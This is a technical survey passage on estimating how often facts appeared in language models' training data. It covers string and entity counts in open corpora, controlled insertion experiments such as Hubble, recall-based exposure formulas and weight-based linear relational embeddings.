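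A linker that needs less compute can be run on larger corpora. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran one called DBpedia Spotlight on the Pile and on a 10% sample of OLMo 2's main training mix. They asked models for the same fact using different names for an entity, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". They compared how well two counts predict whether a model answers correctly: mentions of the entity under the name used in the question, and mentions under all its names.

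The two counts are correlated, so Nishida and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure how closely one count follows accuracy with the effect of the other removed. The table gives the results for Pythia-12B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

| Partial correlation with accuracy | Question uses the main name | Question uses another name |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions under all names | 0.148 | 0.146 |
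| Mentions under the name in the question | −0.009 | 0.064 |

The total count over all names was the better predictor. For questions that used the main name, the count for that name added no predictive power beyond the total. Even the total is a weak predictor of whether a single answer is correct, since a partial correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy.

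Models seem to learn from mentions of an entity under any of its names, but a string search for every name can return mostly irrelevant passages. A reasonable compromise is to search for the main name and any long, distinctive aliases, and to read a sample of the matches. This search would include "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" but not "The Queen City", which is too ambiguous.

### Statements that string searches miss or invent

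An exact search for a whole statement misses every paraphrase, and the count falls quickly as the string gets longer. Vu and colleagues searched for an answer from a school science test, "plastic bags floating in the ocean", in the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl. "Plastic bags" occurred 39,722 times, "plastic bags floating" 34 times, and the full phrase four times. Far more than four pages in that part of the Pile probably say that plastic bags end up in the sea.

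Dolma's counts also leave out nearly all translations because of its English-language filter. The error is likely to be larger for models such as Alibaba's Qwen series, which were trained on a lot of text in other languages.

Co-occurrence counts avoid much of the problem with wording, because names vary less than verbs do, but they include passages that mention both names without stating the fact. Min and colleagues measured how often this matters for their system, described below, which flags a sentence as doubtful if the two names in it never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in OLMo 2's corpus. They took 400 questions that OLMo 2 had answered wrongly with the system in use, and a stronger model identified 385 false sentences in the answers. The system had flagged 190 of these and missed 195. In 123 of the missed sentences, the names occurred together in the corpus, but the sentence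 gave the wrong relation between them.

About a third of the false sentences had a positive co-occurrence count, which would have looked like evidence that the training data stated them. These sentences came from wrong answers, and the share may differ for facts in general. Still, the result shows that low co-occurrence counts deserve particular suspicion. If two politicians appear together in six passages, all six may be lists of guests at the same dinner.

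Min and colleagues also tried requiring the subject, relation and object to occur as one exact phrase. This raised the share of false sentences flagged to about 80%, but the system also looked up information 39% to 51% more often, at least partly because true statements seldom occur in that exact wording either.

### From an open corpus to a closed model

Even a perfect count describes only the corpus searched. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to relate public text to a closed model's behaviour. It tested GPT-4 on pairs of similar tasks that differ in how common they are online. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, but failed when the shift was 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 also scored 42% on the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's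 word game, and 23% on a rare form.

These results are historical and provide little information about current models. They were always modest evidence about training data. They suggest that tasks much more common in public text were also more common in GPT-4's data, but they concern types of task, not individual facts.

Min and colleagues tested this more directly by using counts from OLMo 2's corpus to decide when a model should look something up. Before the model answers, their system counts how often each name in the question appears in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the model what it finds. After each sentence of the answer, a small model extracts the subject, relation and object. If the subject and object never occur together in the corpus, the system searches Wikipedia again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

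In one case, OLMo 2 had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare, so the system searched Wikipedia, and the model correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski. It then invented a name for his mother, "Anna Żuławski". The director's name and the invented name never occurred together in the corpus, and a second search led to the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

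The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The comparison is with the best of the other methods tested on each model, most of which also searched Wikipedia.

| Model | Training corpus | Best other method | With OLMo 2 counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | The one searched | 25.3 | 32.7 | 7.4 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | The one searched | 29.7 | 41.7 | 12.0 |
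| OLMo 2, 32B | The one searched | 37.4 | 46.8 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Undisclosed | 33.5 | 38.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Undisclosed | 35.9 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 60.0 | 64.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-chat | Undisclosed | 51.0 | 59.7 | 8.7 |

Min and colleagues conclude that large web corpora overlap enough for counts from one to be a reliable proxy for counts from the others. The system's gains show that the counts are useful for deciding when to search, but they are much weaker evidence that the counts are close to those in the hidden corpora, because the system hardly uses the size of a count.

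When Min and colleagues raised the threshold for a rare name from 1,000 to 10 million, the score of the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed between 32.2 and 32.7. Counts that were off by a factor of a thousand could therefore have given nearly the same result. The second check depends only on whether a co-occurrence count is zero.

That check would also work if the hidden corpus were completely different. "Anna Żuławski" never occurs with the director's name because the model made her up, and a search of any large collection of accurate text would expose the error. In effect the system uses the corpus as a reference work, so the improvement partly measures how well OLMo 2's corpus covers facts about the world. This may be why the gains for closed models are in the same range as those for OLMo 2. A better test of whether the counts are good estimates would repeat the experiment with a corpus known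 to differ greatly from the model's own. If the gains persisted, they could not be evidence that the two corpora overlap.

Even accurate counts can be of little use for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested models trained on RedPajama and counted how often n-grams from the questions and answers appeared in RedPajama, excluding its books. On questions without an accompanying text, counts for the question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own token probabilities did better on every benchmark. How well a count predicts correct answers is therefore a poor measure of the count's accuracy.

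### Dolma counts applied to Llama and Qwen

He and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, using relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings, and pairs in which one name is far more common than the other. A model may answer yes when asked whether the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but no when the names are reversed. If Dolma's counts also reflect what is common and rare in other training corpora, the same pattern should appear in models trained on undisclosed data.

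The table covers pairs in which one name occurs more than 100,000 times in Dolma and the other fewer than 1,000 times. It gives the share of true facts that each model accepted when the question began with the common name, and then the share when it began with the rare one.

| Relation | OLMo 2, 32B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 71% / 45% | 74% / 55% | 32% / 22% |
| Sibling | 79% / 68% | 88% / 69% | 58% / 45% |
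| Shares a border with | 14.7% / 14.1% | 41% / 46% | 4.8% / 5.7% |

For spouses and siblings, Llama and Qwen followed the same pattern as OLMo 2, and the difference mostly shrank as the rarer name became more common. For borders, OLMo 2 showed no significant difference, while Llama and Qwen did slightly better when the rare name came first. Dolma's counts therefore predicted how Llama and Qwen behaved for spouses and siblings, but not for borders.

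The reversal might mean that the hidden corpora cover places differently, but the test could also have produced it. He and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model answered yes to any of up to 36 combinations of names, and every fact they asked about was true, so a model that answers yes too readily would score well even if it knew few of the facts.

The part of the test that succeeded was also easy to pass. In each pair, one name appears more than 100 times as often in Dolma as the other, and Wikipedia page views would probably also rank Diego Maradona above Raul. The result supports using Dolma to separate famous people from obscure ones in the training data of Llama and Qwen, but it gives no reason to think that a name with 800 occurrences in Dolma has about 800 in theirs.

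### Where counts are likely to carry over

The argument for using counts from an open corpus is that it shares sources with the hidden one. Most developers of large models use Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and a name on hundreds of thousands of web pages will remain in the data under almost any choice of snapshot or filter. Zhang and colleagues give counts for a few phrases in separate parts of RedPajama, which illustrate how much the source matters. Five of these parts are Common Crawl text from 2019 to 2023.

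| Phrase | Common Crawl, lowest and highest year | C4 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manifesto" | 261,659 to 353,273 | 124,171 | 18,970 |
| "for the Communist" | 8,830 to 11,457 | 3,723 | 934 |
| "on Feb 21" | 4,402 to 6,476 | 2,616 | 15 |
| "Published on Feb" | 1,693 to 3,883 | 710 | 0 |
| "21, 1848" | 705 to 1,009 | 353 | 96 |

No count varied by more than a factor of 2.3 from year to year. The phrases have the same frequency order in C4, which also comes from Common Crawl but was filtered differently. The order differs in Wikipedia, where "21, 1848" is more common than "on Feb 21" even though it is the rarest of the five on the web. This is weak evidence, since there are only five phrases, all fairly common and chosen as an illustration. It fits the view that counts carry over well between two collections of web pages, and less well when developers mix web pages with other sources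 in different proportions.

Counts from open corpora fail most clearly for books and other licensed or private text. GPT-4 could complete passages from *A Game of Thrones* although strings from the novel are rare online, so a count from an open web corpus would also have been misleadingly low. The same applies to paywalled newspaper archives and conversations between users and a chatbot. A developer can add millions of statements from such sources to the training data without changing any corpus that outsiders can search.

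Synthetic text causes a similar error, because no open corpus records the exposure it adds. The problem is easier to recognise with recent events. A corpus collected in 2024 contains no reports of matches played in 2025, as Min and colleagues note, so its counts are useless for newer facts.

Filtering can change counts in either direction, because the open corpus has been through filters too. When Vu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their data, the news collection shrank by 37%, film subtitles by 62% and patents by 4%. For a fact found mainly in patents and another found mainly in news stories, removing near-duplicates would raise the ratio of the first count to the second by about 50%. Strict quality filters could have a greater effect on facts that occur mostly in forum posts or product listings.

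### What a zero count means

A count of zero from infini-gram means that the exact token sequence does not occur in the indexed text, but the fact may still appear there under another name or in other words. In Min and colleagues' data, 180 questions contained only names with a count of zero in OLMo 2's corpus. The smallest OLMo 2 model they tested still answered 12.8% of these correctly without looking anything up, slightly more than the 11.1% for questions whose names averaged one to ten occurrences. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since the benchmark includes questions about which of two films came out first. Others may have come from passages that spell the names differently.

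Entity linking also produces misleading zeros. Nishida and colleagues started with 30,560 pairs of a fact and a name but kept only 4,284 for their analysis of the Pile. For the rest, the linker had found no mention of the entity or none under that name. They excluded these zeros partly because a zero could mean either that the Pile lacked the name or that the linker had missed it.

Even if a statement is truly absent from the open corpus, it may appear several times in a larger hidden one. Suppose that both corpora are random samples of the same pool of text, and that the statement occurs λ times on average in a sample the size of the open one. The chance of finding none is *e*^(−λ), which falls below 5% only when λ exceeds about 3. A count of zero in a corpus of 4 trillion tokens is therefore compatible with an average of 3 occurrences in another corpus of that size, or 15 in one of 20 trillion.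 In practice a zero rules out even less, because copies of an article come in clusters and the hidden corpus may have sources that the open one lacks.

A count of zero is more informative when both names in a pair are common. If each name occurs 100,000 times but they never occur in the same passage, unusual spelling is an unlikely explanation, and public web text in that language probably contains few statements connecting them. The developer may still have licensed a text that connects them, such as a biography.

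## Experiments in which the number of repetitions is known

If repetition makes a model more likely to recall a fact, then how well it recalls the fact should indicate how often the fact appeared in its training data. This would be a convenient way to estimate exposure because it requires only text access to the model and no corpus. Researchers have studied the relation between exposure and recall by counting facts in published training corpora and by inserting texts into training data a known number of times.

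### Recall and the logarithm of the count

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that contained both the main name in a trivia question and the name in its answer. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Each tenfold increase in the count raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

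To test whether the documents caused this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first rarely answered those correctly either.

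The counts were rough. In a sample of 300 documents that contained both names, 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the Dolma documents that contained both the subject and the object of each fact. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of facts recalled.

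That figure describes groups of facts with similar counts, and individual facts are much harder to predict. For each language, Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from the others. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been almost as accurate.

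The best cutoff for Catalan was 2,506 documents, but the model recalled 384 facts with lower counts. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. A correct answer in Catalan may therefore be weak evidence of how often the fact appeared in Catalan text.

### What the count leaves out

Two facts with equal co-occurrence counts can differ in how easily a model learns them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, give the example of company headquarters: NVIDIA's location is easier to learn than Apple's, because "Apple" occurs in so many other contexts. They measured this with a quantity based on mutual information:

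*I*(*s*, *o*) = *P*(*s*, *o*) × log₂ [*P*(*s*, *o*) / (*P*(*s*) × *P*(*o*))]

Here *P*(*s*) and *P*(*o*) are the shares of documents that contain the subject and the object, and *P*(*s*, *o*) is the share that contains both. Suppose that two names occur together in 1,000 documents of a 100-million-document corpus. If each name occurs in 10,000 documents, the logarithm is about 10. If each occurs in 100,000, it is about 3.3, and the names would have to occur together in about 2,200 documents to match the first pair's score. An auditor who judged by recall alone could therefore conclude that a fact about obscure names appeared as often as a fact about famous names that was in fact more common.

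Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models on 12,671 facts, asking about each fact in 20 wordings and repeating each question 20 times. They grouped facts with similar scores and measured how much of the variation in accuracy between the groups each score explained. For Pythia-12B, the co-occurrence count explained 60% and the new score 85%. For BLOOM, the figures were 64% and 76%. Including model size in the formula added less than one percentage point, but this does not mean that size is unimportant, because they fitted a separate line for each model and size is constant within a model.

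Even with this many questions per fact, predictions for individual facts were poor. The line based on the co-occurrence count predicted Pythia-12B's accuracy on a single fact with a root-mean-square error of about 30 percentage points. In the four models for which Jiang and colleagues report a ceiling, accuracy also levelled off at 53% to 63% among the highest-scoring facts, where recall barely depends on the count.

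A model can also choose the right answer because that name occurred often in its training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the name that had occurred more often, which in this example is France, the wrong answer. In the small models that the researchers trained, this bias weakened but never disappeared. Success on multiple-choice questions may therefore partly reflect how often the name occurred, even if the training text never stated the fact.

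### Hubble: random insertion at known rates

In natural text, the effect of repetition is hard to isolate because common facts differ from rare ones in many other ways. For example, they tend to appear in more varied wording and in more kinds of document. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by choosing at random which texts to repeat. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, based on the design of Meta's Llama 3, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and one on the same corpus with extra texts inserted.

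The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller collections used fewer levels. They first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the texts, so that the assigned number would be close to the true one. They also kept every inserted text whole when the software cut the corpus into training sequences. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

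On nearly every test, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If nothing else mattered, 16 copies among 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as 320 among 10 trillion. Two corpus sizes are too few to establish such an exact rule, but the results show that different numbers of copies can produce the same recall.

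Model size has the opposite effect. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable after fewer copies.

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, each with all the insertions in one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had no measurable recall of them by the end of training, although those copies count towards exposure as much as any others. The model trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than a model trained on them throughout.

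Paraphrases also had mixed effects. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the biographies and of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies supplied more of the details than the one trained on exact copies, at least when the number of copies was high. But training on paraphrased exam questions did not enable the models to answer the original questions.

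The result also depends on how the question is asked. Given most of a biography as context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens identified the missing detail almost every time after 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the name. On the WinoGrande benchmark, the model did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions as the number of multiple-choice copies in its training data rose.

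### Detecting the inserted texts

Wei and colleagues also ran membership inference tests, which score a text by the probability the model assigns it. They compared texts they had inserted a given number of times with texts from the same collection that they had left out. The table gives the AUC of two of the four tests for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Loss uses the average probability of the whole text, and MinK%++ is a refinement based on the least expected tokens.

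| Texts and test | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known books, loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Little-known books, MinK%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Biographies, loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, MinK%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| MMLU questions, loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
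| MMLU questions, MinK%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

A single copy is barely detectable, and 64 copies are almost always detectable. The AUC rises mainly between about 4 and 64 copies. Above 64 it is almost flat, and with MinK%++ it falls slightly.

Within the useful range, the number of copies that corresponds to a given AUC depends on the kind of text. With MinK%++, an AUC of 0.73 corresponds to 4 copies for MMLU questions but, by interpolation, to about 9 for book passages. An AUC also describes a whole collection of texts, and a single passage provides much less information.

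Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, report a similar ceiling for exact continuation of passages from the Pile. Among passages that Pythia-12B had memorised, the average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions in the corpus rose from 0 to 60. The rise is small partly because they used the same score to select the memorised passages.

### From recall back to a count

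A simple model of these results makes the log-odds of recall depend on the logarithm of exposure. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *n* is the exposure:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*

The constant *a* sets how likely the model is to recall a fact after one exposure, and *b* is the increase in log-odds for every tenfold increase in exposure. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 10^((ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − *a*)/*b*)

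Because *n* is an exponential of the measured quantities, modest errors in them become large factors. The next table uses invented values.

| | Accuracy | *a* | *b* | Estimated *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 50% | −1.5 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy 5 points too high | 55% | −1.5 | 0.50 | 2,520 |
| *a* too low by 0.1 | 50% | −1.6 | 0.50 | 1,585 |
| *b* too low by 0.05 | 50% | −1.5 | 0.45 | 2,154 |
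| All three errors together | 55% | −1.6 | 0.45 | 10,030 |
| All three in the other direction | 45% | −1.4 | 0.55 | 152 |

Small errors in the same direction change the estimate from 1,000 to about 10,000 or 150. The slope in this example is realistic, since BLOOM's rise from 25% to 55% over three tenfold steps is about 0.43 per step. A steeper slope would make the estimates more stable. Jiang and colleagues' typical error for a single fact is 30 points in accuracy, and with the example's shallow slope, an error of that size, from 50% to 80%, would multiply *n* by nearly 600.

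Asking the same question many times reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but it does not remove this error, because the fact may still be easier or harder to learn than others with the same count. Averaging over many facts helps, but it gives only a typical count for the group.

The larger problem is that *a* and *b* are specific to one model. In Hubble, the same number of copies led to different recall depending on the model's size, the corpus size and when the copies appeared during training. The developer of a closed model may withhold all three, or give the corpus size only as a broad range.

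Models of the same size trained on the same text also differ. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of four designs on about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and gave them a multiple-choice test of facts. They counted the sentences that contained both subject and object, and fitted a slightly different curve in which accuracy after *x* such sentences is:

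1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^α

The exponent α varies by model, and a higher value means faster learning. Solving for 50% accuracy gives 836 sentences for a GPT-2-based model with about 209 million parameters (α = 0.084), 241 for a Llama-based model of about the same size (α = 0.103), and 110 for a Llama-based model with 360 million parameters (α = 0.120). An auditor who observed 50% accuracy but did not know the model's design could misestimate the number of sentences by a factor of more than seven, even though all three models were trained on the same corpus.

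The number format used in training is another undisclosed setting. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models trained with simulated 4-bit arithmetic needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall as models trained with the usual 16-bit format, or 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed with web text. Their overall prediction error was only about 0.5% and 2% higher, respectively. The effect on recall is smaller than the other effects, but it hardly shows in prediction error, which developers usually use to judge a training run.

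To fit *a* and *b* to the closed model itself, an outsider would need to know how often some facts appeared in its training data, which is the information they lack. Counts from an open corpus could be used instead. For trivia questions, Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the document counts in four large corpora, although they discarded questions with a count of zero. But as with search hits, a curve fitted to counts from Dolma would estimate how often a fact appears in Dolma, not in the closed model's training data.

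### One observation, two unknowns

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses recall to estimate the size of closed models. Nikolić gave models short extracts from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models were right more often. He combined each model's results into one score and fitted a curve relating that score to the number of parameters in 19 open dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two.

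Nikolić's method works only if differences in recall come from model size, so it assumes that training exposed every model to the famous texts about equally. Estimating exposure instead requires knowing the model's size. If a closed model completes *Hamlet* unusually well, it may be large, or its developer may have repeated a collection of classics several times during training. The completions alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

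Nikolić supports the assumption by showing that the same texts tend to be easier for different models. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.906 for the famous texts and 0.428 for four obscure ones. But similar rankings do not establish equal exposure. If one developer repeated every classic five times, they could all become easier for its model without changing order. Some texts also have more predictable language, which would make the rankings similar however often the texts appeared in each model's training data. The comparison with the obscure texts is also weak because, with only four items, swapping two in a ranking changes the correlation considerably.

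The size estimates are also less accurate for many large models because they are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nikolić's curve gave an estimate of 198 billion parameters for one such model that has 1 trillion. He therefore reports only lower bounds for these models and for closed models, whose design is unknown.

The same difficulty arises with facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, using a calibration on 93 open models. The 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three in each direction. To estimate size, the method takes the rarity of the facts as given.

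A formula from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, shows what an error of that size would do to an estimate of exposure. They asked 16 dense open models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how real and relevant the references were, from 0 to 1. Their best fit for the log-odds of this score was:

1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19

*P* is the number of parameters in billions. *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index, used as a proxy for how often the topic appeared in training. The formula gives a score of 0.5 for each of the following combinations.

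| Parameters | Scholarly works on the topic |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | about 70,000 |
| 300 billion | about 2,100 |
| 1 trillion | about 43 |

A threefold error in model size changes the implied frequency by a factor of about 34. Even if the size were known, errors would still be large, because the formula explains only 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues found that models of equal size could differ in score by up to 0.23, which under the formula corresponds to at least a hundredfold difference in frequency. These factors apply to topics and references, and may differ for other kinds of fact.

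Adding more facts does not solve the problem, because each fact has its own unknown exposure. An independent estimate of the model's size, for example from the speed and price of the service, would remove one unknown, but the effects of corpus size, timing and design would remain.

### Rankings and lower bounds

Comparisons within one model avoid part of the difficulty. If two facts share the same *a* and *b*, subtracting their equations removes *a*:

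log₁₀(*n*₁/*n*₂) = (*L*₁ − *L*₂)/*b*

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the log-odds of recall. As long as *b* is positive, the fact that the model recalls better has the higher exposure, whatever the model's size. The ratio still depends on *b*. With accuracies of 60% and 40%, it is about 42 if *b* is 0.50 and 63 if *b* is 0.45.

Ranking facts by recall indicates their relative exposure only if the facts are similar. All the details in a Hubble biography appeared equally often, yet the models remembered occupations, email addresses and identification codes differently from other details. Ranking these details by recall would have suggested differences in exposure that did not exist. Comparisons are safer between facts that share the same relation, language and question wording, and whose names are about equally common. Comparing groups of such facts is safer still, because a single pair can easily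 be ranked in the wrong order.

Recall can also provide a lower bound on the number of repetitions. If a model without access to search correctly gives a long random code, its training data almost certainly included that code at least once. Correctly recalling an ordinary fact is weaker evidence, because the model may have guessed it, inferred it from other facts or learned it in another language.

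Setting a higher lower bound requires knowing the fewest exposures from which a model can learn a fact. In Lu and Zhang's small models, facts that appeared eight times or fewer among web text were rarely learned. But in Hubble, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens. A large closed model may need fewer exposures than a small one for the same recall, so a cautious lower bound for most facts stays close to one.

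Failure to recall a fact does not set a comparable upper bound on how often it appeared in training. BLOOM missed roughly four in ten questions even when about 10,000 documents contained both names, and Hubble's models forgot texts that appeared only early in training. A closed model may also refuse to give an answer it has stored. Li estimates that refusals can lower a heavily safety-trained model's score by tens of percentage points.

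## Estimates read from a model's weights

A correct answer shows that a model can recall a fact, but someone with the weights can also examine how the network gets from the name in the question to the name in the answer. Merullo and colleagues found that this path tends to be simpler for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, and they tried to estimate counts from its simplicity. Their method is meant for models with open weights but undisclosed training data, such as Llama and Qwen.

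### One matrix in place of many layers

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, its *hidden state*, and updates this list in a series of layers. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", the early layers add information about him to the hidden state at "Davis". Later layers pass the relevant part to the last word, and the final hidden state there determines the next token, "trumpet". The calculation between these two hidden states is mostly non-linear, so a small change in the input can have very different effects for different subjects.

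For some relations, however, a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the later layers with a single matrix and an offset, which together form a *linear relational embedding* (LRE):

**o** ≈ β*W***s** + **b**

Here **s** is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and **o** is the final hidden state that determines the answer. Each relation has one matrix *W* and one offset **b** for all subjects, so the same pair should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

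Both come from the model itself. For one example subject, Hernandez and colleagues calculate how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. This table of slopes is called the Jacobian. If hidden states were single numbers, and *s* = 2 gave *o* = 5 with a slope of 3, the approximation would be *o* = 3*s* − 1, which predicts 5.3 for *s* = 2.1. They average the slopes and offsets over eight subjects. The average works for other subjects only if the slope is similar for all of them. The average slope tends to be too shallow, so they multiply it by a constant, β.

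Two scores measure how good the approximation is. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model choose the same next token. *Causality* tests whether the LRE can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take the final hidden state **o**′ that leads to "guitar" for Cat Stevens and work backwards to the necessary change in **s**:

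Δ**s** = *W*⁻¹(**o**′ − **o**)

They add this change to the hidden state at "Davis" and let the model finish its calculation. In practice they use an approximate inverse, because the exact one is unstable. Causality is the share of such edits that produce the new answer. Merullo and colleagues generally prefer it to faithfulness, because a barely trained model that gives every subject the same answer can score high on faithfulness.

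Some relations have no good LRE even though the model knows the facts. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

All of this requires open weights, because fitting *W* requires calculating gradients through the network, and measuring causality requires overwriting a hidden state partway through a calculation. An interface that returns only text or token probabilities allows neither.

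### Co-occurrence and causality

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs for 24 factual relations in GPT-J and in two OLMo models of about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted names in the blocks of text used at each stage of training and compared the counts with eight saved versions of the model. These counts include any repeated passes over the same text, so they are closer to the model's actual exposure than an ordinary corpus count.

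A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated more strongly with its causality score (Pearson correlation of 0.82) than did the frequency of its subjects alone (0.66) or its objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count reached about 1,000 for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good LREs at that point.

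A low causality score can indicate that facts were rare in the training data even when the model recalls them well. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%, and the names of star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in its training data.

The thresholds apply to averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how often any single fact occurred. They are also less useful for inferring frequency from a good LRE, because some relations below the threshold had good LREs too. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues note that co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often a text states such things.

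### Predicting counts

To estimate counts for individual names, Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which here averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. For each fact, the inputs were the model's probability for the correct answer, its accuracy on the prompt, and several versions of faithfulness and causality. The output was either the count for the object alone or the co-occurrence count. They tested the forest on relations and objects it had not been trained on.

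Within the larger OLMo model, about 70% of the estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 8, compared with 67 when the forest used only probabilities and accuracy. For co-occurrence counts, the corresponding errors were factors of about 7 and 10, and the share of estimates within a factor of ten was not clearly better than guessing the average.

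They then trained the forest on one model and tested it on the other, treating the second model's data as if it were secret. The table gives the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten, with the reported margins.

| Count predicted | Trained on | Tested on | With LRE scores | Probabilities and accuracy only | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo | GPT-J | 65 ± 12 | 42 ± 10 | 31 ± 15 |
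| Object | GPT-J | OLMo | 49 ± 12 | 41 ± 9 | 41 ± 17 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo | GPT-J | 76 ± 12 | 66 ± 9 | 57 ± 15 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | OLMo | 68 ± 8 | 60 ± 7 | 67 ± 16 |

The method clearly helped with objects in GPT-J, but the gain in the other direction was small compared with the error margins. Co-occurrence counts are the closest of these quantities to the frequency of a fact. For these counts, the method beat guessing by 19 points in one direction, though the error margins overlapped, and by one point in the other. Merullo and colleagues describe the results for pairs as barely better than the baseline.

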